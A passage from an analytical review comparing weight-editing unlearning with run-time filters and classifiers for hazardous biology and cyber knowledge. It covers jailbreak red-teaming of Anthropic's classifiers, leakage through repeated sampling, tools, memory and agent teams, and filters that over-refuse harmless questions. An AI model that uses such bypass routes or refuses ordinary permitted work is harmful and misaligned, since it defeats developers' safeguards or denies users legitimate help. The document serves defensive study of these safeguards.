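| None | 72.7 | 47.4 | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| RMU | 35.7 | 38.8 | 51.3 | 19.8 |
| Attention-Shifting | 27.7 | 33.8 | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| SEGUE (run-time) | 31.8 | 32.4 | 58.4 | 32.3 |
| ST2U (run-time) | 28.0 | 30.5 | 60.6 | 13.8 |

The last column is slightly unfair to the edits because it counts every disclosure by an edited model, but for the run-time methods it counts only knowledge that returned after a successful correction. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two edits. Attention-Shifting had the lower biology score, close to chance, yet it revealed restricted knowledge in almost half of its written answers, compared with a fifth for RMU. A low WMDP score therefore appears to be a poor guide to what a model will write. RMU's low disclosure rate may partly reflect general damage,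 since RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 points in this test.

ST2U also helped in conversations that mixed one WMDP question with five ordinary ones. Restricted knowledge appeared in 15.7 percent of these conversations with the memory and 40.4 percent without it. Because ST2U still failed in about one conversation in six, it needs a second defence. A filter that checks the whole answer before releasing it, like AegisLLM's evaluator, could in principle catch re-entry, but the user would have to wait for the answer to finish.

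### Asking the same question many times

Researchers usually test an edited model by having it pick the most probable token at every step, which always produces the same answer. Chatbots normally choose at random among the probable tokens, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what a user could get from $k$ attempts:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

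$S_j$ scores how much answer $j$ reveals, from 0 to 1, and the formula takes the most revealing of the $k$ answers. If each answer has an independent chance $p$ of revealing a fact completely and otherwise reveals nothing, the formula becomes $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.02$, a single answer reveals the fact 2 percent of the time, but at least one of 128 answers reveals it 92 percent of the time.

The researchers tested this on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using a one-billion-parameter model and sampling its answers with high randomness. NPO is an editing method that trains a model to be less likely to give the answers it should forget. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during editing and adds those that leak forgotten information to the forget set.

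| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The second row of the table makes Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current editing methods give only an "illusion" of forgetting look too strong. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, so it must have been guessing, yet its score also rose, to 0.622. In another of their tests, a retrained model answered 64 times when asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and gave the correct number, 669, once. Only the gap between NPO and the retrained model, 0.12 after 128 answers, is good evidence of leftover knowledge.

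The measure also assumes that someone can recognise the best answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues had an answer key, which an attacker with 128 conflicting answers would not have. This probably matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often quickly test whether code works.

On WMDP biology, a language model judged written answers from Zephyr-7B after an RMU edit. The edited model revealed more hazardous knowledge as the number of answers increased when its output was very random, but almost none when randomness was low. An API owner controls the randomness and could lower it to limit the leakage, though the answers would be less varied. A model edited with NPO revealed nothing at either setting because it wrote gibberish.

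The multiple-choice version of this test is less informative because a system that picks letters at random will choose the right one at least once in eight attempts about 90 percent of the time. AegisLLM's deflector would therefore do badly on it without revealing anything.

Chen and colleagues also drew 32 answers for each prompt, which raised disclosure to 38.0 percent for RMU and 19.3 percent for ST2U. Repeated questions therefore weaken both weight edits and run-time steering, but an owner who watches the traffic can notice a user who keeps asking.

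### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and acceptable content. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

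*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first system increased computing costs by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. Further testing revealed attacks that got past the classifiers, in some cases because the answers looked harmless without the question. Such attacks tend to make the model less capable, which gives some protection even when a filter fails. Two attacks that disguised the answer in other ways lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

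The successor evaluates each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It works in two stages so that the more compute-intensive classifier doesn't have to process everything. The first stage is a linear probe on activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

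If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A suspicious score of 2 from the probe and a reassuring −1 from the classifier would give 0.65. Because the probe can only pass an exchange on for a closer look, many false alarms are acceptable. During a month of trials on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

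Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of the system. The attackers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk failure if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives the amount of computing relative to their version of the first system.

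| System | Relative cost | High-risk failures | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

This is much stronger evidence than a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, because the attackers could adapt to the system. They spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. The one high-risk failure took 30 hours to find.

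The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, and there would be one or none about 12 percent of the time. The final version also refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it. Its refusal rate of 0.05 percent is far below the 0.38 percent published in 2025, but much closer to the 0.073 percent refused by the team's own version of the older design.

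Experts outside the paid programme found methods that defeated the version with two language-model stages on a wide range of questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Failure counts from paid volunteers may therefore understate what a well-resourced attacker could do.

Anthropic has since used similar filters more aggressively on stronger models. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such switch in more than 95 percent of sessions. The company acknowledged at launch that it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In August 2026, an update described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reduced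 biology-related switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Everyday health and educational questions had caused some of these switches.

### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitoring

OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. Related content then goes to a check that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, screens for harmful exchanges from the start.

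OpenAI's first stage recognises a question's subject, much as AegisLLM's orchestrator does. AegisLLM refuses any question the orchestrator flags, so flagging too much biology would block questions from students and doctors. OpenAI's system would only send those questions to a second check.

OpenAI applied its biology safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as high-risk in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

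Less public evidence exists about how well OpenAI's complete system works. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the largest of the three models refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of safe ones. SecureBio, which helped write WMDP, reports that the best systems refuse more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts by combining safeguards inside and outside the model.

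OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks in more detail, but the company ran those tests without its production classifiers, so the results measure the model's trained refusals and not the protection that users meet. In one test, an automated attacker gets several attempts and can adjust to earlier answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so persistence can make an attacker's later attempts harder.

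### Whether these companies edit the weights

Anthropic's public models evidently depend on safeguards other than removal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights. The public gets Fable, with strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and approved users get Mythos, with looser ones. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Because the two share weights, Anthropic can't have edited that ability out of Fable alone.

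This is close to the structured access that Li and colleagues proposed, except that they wanted the public to have an edited model. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for cybersecurity, reporting some of Astra's results under a special level of access called Daybreak Blue rather than the default configuration. Its safety overview for Astra describes training against jailbreaks, stricter refusals for suspicious users and monitoring of the model's actions, but does not mention removing hazardous knowledge from the weights.

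## When the model can look things up

Most tests of weight editing and run-time filters give a model only a question. In ordinary use, a model may also search the web, run other programs (its *tools*), keep notes between conversations and work in a team with other models. Developers call such a model an agent. It does tasks for the user, unlike the filtering agents in AegisLLM and ALU. Editing the weights doesn't change copies of a fact stored elsewhere, so an agent may be able to look up what the edit removed.

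### Reading a fact in the prompt

The clearest evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models trained on data with most of the dangerous biology filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Experts were meant to know the answers already, and non-experts to find the questions hard without the abstract but trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the models trained on filtered data did well, as did the model trained on unfiltered data.

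The test is easy by design, because each abstract contains the answer. It shows that a model can pick a dangerous fact it never learned out of an abstract, but not that it could find the right paper or combine information from several.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had predicted this result. They write $M$ for the original model, $\hat{M}$ for the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ for the forbidden material, and argue that a suitable prompt can make the two behave alike:

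$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that must not reason about tigers. The model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model also needs them to understand zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning is not enough and that developers also need to filter content. They offer an argument rather than an experiment, but it applies to any method that leaves related knowledge in place.

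Some edits do stop a model from using a fact in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues applied representation rerouting to their data-filtered models, the models tended not to answer correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found the same effect with harmless data and treated it as a fault. They edited Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B to forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt. After an RMU edit, both models scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by a language model. In one case, the edited Gemma's reply was a single syllable, repeated many times.

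Peng and colleagues fixed this by adding a third term to the training loss. The term keeps the edited model's replies close to the original's whenever the prompt supplies the fact. The scores rose to 0.99 for Gemma and 0.97 for Qwen, and the models still failed to recall the authors unaided.

That repair makes sense for a customer's own records, but in a biology edit it would remove a useful protection. A perfectly edited model should behave like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which could still use a dangerous paper when given one. Blocking that use requires a cruder edit that disrupts the model's knowledge of the whole subject, and this protection is also easier to undo. None of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

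### Searching for a forgotten fact

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen-3-4B with NPO and then let it use tools such as web search itself. The forget sets covered famous people and the Harry Potter books, so they contained nothing hazardous. The scores measure how much of the forgotten material appeared in the answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

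| Model | Famous people, no tools | Famous people, with tools | Harry Potter, no tools | Harry Potter, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.7 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| NPO, then tool training | not reported | 47.5 | not reported | 15.8 |

With tools, the edited model revealed more about the famous people than the unedited model did without them. But tools also helped the unedited model, so it is better to compare the first two rows. Editing lowered the score for famous people by 13.1 points without tools and by 6.0 with them. For Harry Potter, the reductions were 28.2 and 13.5. A little under half of the edit's effect remained with tools. On a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, only about a quarter remained.

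The last row shows the result of further training in a simulated agent. A separate language model scored each complete run, including the searches. It gave +1 for a safe refusal or an uninformative answer, −0.5 for risky searching that exposed nothing, and −2 for revealing the forbidden answer. This training teaches the model not to search for the forbidden answer, but it also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts about famous people from 60.6 to 55.8. Chen and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the prompts and the tools. An adversary who can also retrain the weights is a harder case, because fine-tuning is what taught the model not to search.

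In another study, access to search made edited agents' answers less accurate overall. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied three editing methods to two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on TOFU's invented authors, with an offline copy of the web to search. On average, search lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 29.7 to 12.9 percent for authors the models were meant to forget and from 34.9 to 17.3 percent for the others. Qwen3-8B often returned nothing. A weak agent can therefore seem to have forgotten something when it is only using its tools badly.

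In the same study, stored notes raised the scores for forgotten authors in five of six cases. Lin and colleagues think the memory restored what the edit had removed. However, according to the caption of their system diagram, the shared memory and search files contain no record of the forgotten author. If that holds for the whole experiment, the notes must have helped in some other way.

### Leaks outside the final answer

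In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked six outputs for leaked secrets: the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' results, the retrieved documents, the final answer and a summary requested by the testers. A secret counted as leaked if it appeared in any of them. The secrets were invented personal details, such as dates of birth. In each experiment, the researchers put them in only one place: the weights, the prompt or a store of documents the agent could search.

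When the secret was in the prompt or the store, agents leaked it on 22 to 86 percent of queries. The standard unlearning benchmarks TOFU and MUSE would miss these leaks because they only test what is in the weights. When the secret was in the weights, none of twenty published editing methods demonstrably removed it. Some left it easy to extract and others broke the agent. The only method that achieved selective forgetting was a run-time defence that corrupts the model's input.

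Run-time methods also had failures. One filter scrubbed the agent's reasoning, and the requested date of birth disappeared from the final answer, but it still appeared verbatim in the search tool's result.

Whether that matters depends on who sees the tool's results. A hospital deleting a patient's record has to worry about every log file. For hazardous knowledge, the owner of a private model can show users only the final answer, so a dangerous passage in a hidden search result doesn't reach anyone. But someone running the agent on their own computer can read all six outputs. The leak rates in *K-Bench* therefore overstate the danger from a well-run API, but they do show that checking only the final answer can miss leaks.

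### Notes that bring a fact back

An agent with a permanent memory can indirectly undo an edit. It may retrieve an old note about the forgotten fact, use it in a reply, and save that reply as a new note. Or, after the owner deletes the note, the agent may write it again from what is left in the weights. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *backflow*.

One remedy removes the fact from memory before changing the weights, so that the training does not draw on notes that still contain it. The system blocks the note that contains the fact, then uses a record to find the summaries and other entries that came from it. It deletes the entries that have no other source and keeps the rest. Then it trains the model to answer questions about the fact as a network with random weights would.

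The test used medical exam questions and II-Medical-8B, a model built for medicine. The data included no real patients or weapons-related material. The memory's accuracy fell from 78 to 14 percent on 100 questions to be forgotten and rose slightly, from 54 to 56 percent, on the questions to be retained.

The evidence that backflow does much harm is weaker. Before the procedure, the whole agent answered 89.3 percent of the questions it was meant to forget, and afterwards it answered 73.0 percent. Editing the weights alone reduced this to 74.3 percent, and clearing the memory alone reduced it to 85.7 percent. Clearing the memory as well as editing the weights lowered the figure by another 1.3 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. This step had a larger effect on a privacy test, which measures whether an attacker can tell which questions the model was trained on. It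 raised the score from 0.834 to 0.895, where 1 means that the attacker can't tell at all.

### Teams that share one model

In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which three copies of an edited model each answer a question and a fourth copy combines their answers. When asked directly about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, a Llama-3.1-8B model edited with SimNPO reproduced 16.2 percent of the forgotten wording. The team's final answer reproduced 28.6 percent.

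Messages that reveal little separately can reveal everything together. Suppose a secret has $N$ independent parts, each with $q$ equally likely values, and each message discloses one part. A reader who sees one message has to guess the rest and succeeds with probability

$$q^{-(N-1)}$$

while a reader who sees all $N$ messages has the whole secret. With three parts and ten values each, that is one chance in a hundred against certainty. In one of the paper's cases, the model refused to give an email address when asked directly, but the team's messages gave away its format, the name and the domain.

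To reduce such leaks, Liu and colleagues trained the shared model against a separate language model that tried to reconstruct the forgotten facts from the team's messages, singly and together. They compared this with training that penalised only leaks in final answers. From final answers alone, the reconstructing model recovered almost the same amount after either kind of training, 14.9 and 14.7 percent. When it could read all the messages, it recovered 19.3 percent after the new training and 41.8 percent after the answer-only training, a difference that a test of final answers would have missed.

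In fairly few cases, the reconstructing model could recover the complete fact from the pooled messages but not from any single message. This happened in 14 of 200 questions with the answer-only training and in 3 with the new training. The study used WMDP's biology questions only as an ordinary multiple-choice test, on which the new method scored 27.9 percent. It did not measure whether a team leaks hazardous knowledge.

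### A filter around the whole system

A filter can read text from any source. An owner who runs the whole agent can use one to check the search query, the page that comes back, the saved notes, the messages between team members and the final answer. Weight editing can't change a web page. Chen and colleagues suggest run-time monitors and limits on tool access for the leaks that their training did not stop.

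The filter then has many more decisions to make. If it wrongly stops 0.5 percent of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless task with 40 steps has an 18 percent chance of being interrupted. Checking each step separately also misses anything that is dangerous only in combination, like the pieces of the email address. Shumailov and colleagues, who want more filtering, concede that it can probably do only so much, because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context. The filter probably has to judge the whole record of a task so far, much as Anthropic's newer classifier judges an answer together with the conversation before it.

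AegisLLM was not built for models that can look things up, since its agents read only the user's question and the finished answer. None of the 2026 studies described here used hazardous knowledge to test a filter that reads every step of an agent's work. *K-Bench* comes closest, but it used personal data, and the filter in its example targeted the reasoning rather than the tool results.

O'Brien and colleagues describe how an owner could train a model without the dual-use facts and keep them in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. Checking an account is far easier than deciding whether a paragraph of virology is dangerous. But this restricts only what is in the database, so a model that can also search the open web may find some of the same facts there.

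Anyone who runs an open-weight model chooses its tools and can leave out the filter. Casper and colleagues list protection against added search tools as an unsolved problem for these models, because the edits that stop a model from using retrieved text do not survive tampering.

### Whether missing background still matters

The best remaining argument for removing knowledge from the weights is that a search engine is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the subject. A model without that knowledge may search for the wrong things, rely on the worse of two papers, or miss a step that a paper has left out. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field on the web, and they find it intuitive that the same may hold for models. To their knowledge, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

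The tests with tools don't settle whether a model that hasn't learned a subject can make up for it by looking things up. A question about a famous person can be answered with little background knowledge, and the open-book biology test gave the model the right abstract. A proper test would give the same search tool to two models that differ only in whether they had learned the subject, and set both a long task that requires finding and combining sources.

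O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that a model adds much when the dangerous text is easy to find, since a person could use the same search tool without the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) give some reason to think otherwise. They compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models helped substantially, and 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. But the study did not compare a model that knows the subject with one that has to look it up, so it can't show how much of that help would disappear if developers removed the knowledge from the weights.

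## What each approach costs legitimate users and operators

Both approaches also affect people who have no interest in weapons. A student may get a wrong answer from an edited model or a needless refusal from a filter. The operator pays for a training run to edit the model, or for extra computing on every question to run a filter.

### What RMU takes from neighbouring subjects

MMLU includes virology and computer security, which border on the WMDP material, and college biology and computer science, which are further from it. Li and colleagues report accuracy in all four before and after editing with RMU, in percent:

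| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B dropped to the level of random guessing in virology, and all three models lost at least 20 points in computer security. The models kept most of their accuracy in college biology and college computer science. Those two tests have only 144 and 100 questions, respectively, so a change of a few points may be due to chance.

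These losses are hard to see in the average because the two neighbouring subjects account for only 166 (virology) and 100 (computer security) of MMLU's 14,042 questions. Zephyr-7B answered 87 of the virology questions correctly before the edit and 43 after it, and its correct answers in computer security fell from 65 to 45. If every question counts equally, those 64 lost answers lower the average by 64/14,042, or 0.46 percentage points. Nearly half of the one-point fall in Zephyr's average therefore comes from 2 percent of the test, but someone who saw only the average would probably think the model had become slightly worse in every subject.

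This happens partly because RMU's retain set consists of general Wikipedia articles, which do little to protect introductory virology in particular. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives another cause, which is that RMU disturbs activations without first picking out the features that carry the hazardous content, even though hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap in those activations.

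Users may also not notice the damage, because an edited model may answer anyway where a filter would refuse.

### Harmless questions that a filter blocks

Cai and colleagues measured how often AegisLLM flagged MMLU questions, nearly all of which it should have let through. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after they tuned the orchestrator's prompt.

| Model | MMLU questions flagged | MMLU accuracy |
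|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.9 → 1.4 | 79.2 → 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.7 → 4.9 | 78.5 → 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (8B) | 12.7 → 7.5 | 63.6 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.4 → 8.3 | 59.8 → 58.4 |

Tuning reduced false flags for two models and increased them for the other two. The paper reports "a notable 5.2% improvement in MMLU performance" for the DeepSeek model, but that figure is the drop in its flag rate, and its accuracy fell. GPT-4o's 3.7-point drop in accuracy is also hard to explain by flags alone, since answering another 1.2 percent of the questions at random should lower accuracy by less than one point.

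Llama wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of the test questions. If the test had MMLU's usual mix of subjects, only 1.9 percent of its questions were on virology and computer security, so most of the false flags must have been on other subjects. The filter therefore harms performance on a wider range of subjects than RMU does.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless questions a day. At Llama's rate it would wrongly block

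$$0.083 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 83{,}000$$

of them, and at Qwen's rate 14,000. Now add 100 hazardous questions and let the filter catch 98, which is Llama's average rate on WMDP. The share of flags that are justified is

$$\frac{98}{98 + 83{,}000} \approx 0.12\%$$

or about one in 850. The operator couldn't afford to have people review the flags, and a single flag would be almost worthless as evidence against a user. Anthropic's newest classifiers, which flagged 0.05 percent of real queries, would stop about 500 questions a day on the same service.

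The figure of 83,000 is only as good as the assumption that real questions resemble MMLU, and they mostly don't. MMLU is an exam, with a large share of science and medicine. People ask a general chatbot to rewrite emails and plan holidays, and a filter for bioweapons should rarely stumble over those. That suggests a lower rate. On the other hand, a hospital or a security company would send far more questions close to the forbidden subjects. Cai and colleagues had also tuned the orchestrator on 50 MMLU questions labelled harmless, so its rate on unfamiliar harmless questions could be higher. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own traffic. (On PHTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, AegisLLM refused barely more than the unprotected model.)

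Sanyal and Mandal ran a similar check on ALU, giving it 75 forbidden TOFU authors and 100 questions unrelated to them. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ALU withheld information on seven of the questions. They report no significant loss with larger models. With only 100 questions, seven errors are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 percent.

### Blocking one use of an idea and keeping another

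Ideally, a defence would stop harmful uses of a concept without affecting harmless ones. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether weight editing can do this. They built 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. Each pair has one text that uses the concept harmfully and one that uses it harmlessly. They trained models on both kinds of text, then edited the models to forget the harmful texts, using the harmless ones as the retain set.

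A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, both for harm on harmful questions and for helpfulness on harmless ones. *Contextual separation* is the difference:

$$\text{separation} = \text{help} - \text{harm}$$

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Version | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of text | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
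| Then edited with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then edited with SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then edited with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless texts and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU did best of the weight edits but reached only half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful texts. Gradient ascent removed the harmful knowledge along with nearly everything else. In the Qwen family, RMU's separation improved with size, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion, so results from small models may understate how well it works in larger ones.

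A developer also can't predict which concepts editing will damage. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four editing methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst-separated for all four on Llama. Shrinking the forget set made little difference.

The separation score can hide differences in harm that matter for weapons risks. A model with 0.8 for help and 0.5 for harm gets the same 0.3 as one with 0.3 for help and zero for harm. The benchmark also leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so its results are more relevant to fraud and disinformation than to WMDP's subjects. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could partly separate them by style.

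If a model can still use a fact for a harmless purpose, the fact is still in the weights. An edit that perfectly separated harmless uses from harmful ones would therefore only suppress the fact, and would lose the main advantage that supporters of editing claim over filters. Refusal training beat every edit in the table, which is consistent with this, although Kale and Harris caution that they tested it on questions much like its training data and did not check whether the ability was gone.

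A filter reads the question, so it can judge the intended use directly, but in practice it may not. Because of its list of chemical names, ALU withheld answers to questions only indirectly related to a listed compound. Sanyal and Mandal call this "desirable behavior" in an unlearning system, though a chemistry teacher would probably consider it a fault.

### One training run against calls on every question

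RMU takes little compute compared with other training, and the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original. Finding good settings takes more. Li and colleagues searched over the layer, from the third to the last, and three lengths of training. Trying every combination on Zephyr-7B's 32 layers would take 90 runs, not counting any tuning of the two loss constants.

A filter made of language-model calls costs little to set up and then adds to the bill for every question. In AegisLLM, a question that passes needs three calls: the orchestrator, the responder and the evaluator. A blocked one needs only the orchestrator. For the million harmless questions above, with 83,000 blocked, that makes

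$$917{,}000 \times 3 + 83{,}000 = 2{,}834{,}000$$

calls, against a million without the filter. The calls are not equally expensive, since the orchestrator and evaluator write less than a full answer, but the orchestrator has to read 16 worked examples each time.

ALU needs more, because its critic rates all five rewrites for each forbidden target against every target found. If each step is a separate call and the answer mentions $m$ targets, the total is

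$$3 + 5m + 5m^2$$

which is 13 calls for one target and 33 for two. An answer that mentions none needs about two.

Sanyal and Mandal nevertheless describe ALU's running time as effectively constant, however long the target list is. They give these times in seconds, all with Qwen-2.5 14B. NPO, SNAP and SCRUB edit the weights, while ICUL puts special examples in the prompt.

| Method | 20 targets | 40 targets | 100 targets | 200 targets |
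|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | "constant" | "constant" | "constant" | 4,017 |
| SNAP | 591 | 927 | 1,824 | not scalable |
| SCRUB | 204 | 321 | 509 | 973 |
| ICUL | 9 | 14 | 32 | 61 |
| ALU | "constant" | "constant" | "constant" | 36 |

The table is weak evidence for the claim. It gives one measured time for ALU, at 200 targets, and a symbol for "constant" in place of the other three, so it doesn't show whether the time is constant. NPO gets the same symbol, although the paper argues that editing methods need more computation because they must train again for each new target. If ALU does take 36 seconds for any number of targets, ICUL is faster for up to 100 targets.

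The larger problem is that the table sets a cost paid once beside a cost paid repeatedly. An edit that takes $C$ seconds becomes cheaper than a filter that adds $c$ seconds per question after $C/c$ questions. If ALU's 36 seconds is the time for one question, as the explanation in the paper suggests, NPO's 4,017 seconds of training pays for itself after

$$\frac{4{,}017}{36} \approx 112$$

questions. A million questions a day would keep 417 copies of ALU busy around the clock, if each handled one question at a time.

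So agents save computation, as their supporters claim, only where the rules change very often or traffic is very light. This objection applies to agents but not to all filters, since Anthropic's probe adds almost no computation to each answer.

### Changing the rules and checking them

Agent filters appear easier to change than weights. To forbid a new subject, ALU's operator adds a name to a list, and AegisLLM's operator rewrites a prompt. A developer who edits weights has to assemble a forget set, train, and test the new model for damage. Where customers fine-tune their own versions through the API, Li and colleagues propose that the owner edit each version after the fine-tuning, so one change of policy could mean hundreds of training runs, while a filter in front of all those versions would need changing only once.

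Long lists do carry some risk. Sanyal and Mandal tested lists of 1,000 names, most of them taken at random from the US census, and found that ALU let through a few indirect references to the real targets. (Elsewhere in the same paper they write that they saw no indirect leakage in any setting.)

Mistakes are also easier to correct in a filter. If it blocks questions about a common medicine, the operator can add an exception the same day. The developer of an edited model can restore the original weights, but that also restores the hazardous knowledge. Restoring only the lost topic takes another training run, and the next edit may affect that topic again.

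An auditor can read a filter's rules and the reason AegisLLM's orchestrator writes for each verdict. Edited weights contain no readable list of forbidden subjects, so an auditor can only check them by questioning the model about each one. But an auditor can't predict from a filter's rules how a model will apply them. Before tuning, AegisLLM flagged 2.9 percent of MMLU questions with Qwen and 12.7 percent with the DeepSeek model. An operator who swaps models therefore has to measure the flag rates again, even if the policy stays the same.

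Methods that steer activations also need retuning for each new model. Turani and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU, and they attribute this to WMDP testing reasoning more than recall of single facts.

### Why cybersecurity is the hard case

Cybersecurity is harder than biology because defenders need much of what WMDP tests. The terms that Li and colleagues used to find texts for the cyber forget set include "fuzzing" (feeding a program malformed input to see whether it crashes) and "dynamic analysis" (watching a program while it runs). Software companies do both to find their own flaws. The terms for the matching retain set, such as "databases" and "operating systems", cover general computing rather than defence, and Li and colleagues did not use that set for RMU in the end.

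The fall in computer security scores is therefore an expected result of such an edit. Yi-34B, which had been very good at the subject, lost 38 points. Filtering is equally hard, because an administrator testing the company's own server and an attacker testing someone else's can send exactly the same question. They differ in who they are and whether they have permission, which a filter cannot determine from the question alone.

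### Giving approved users the full model

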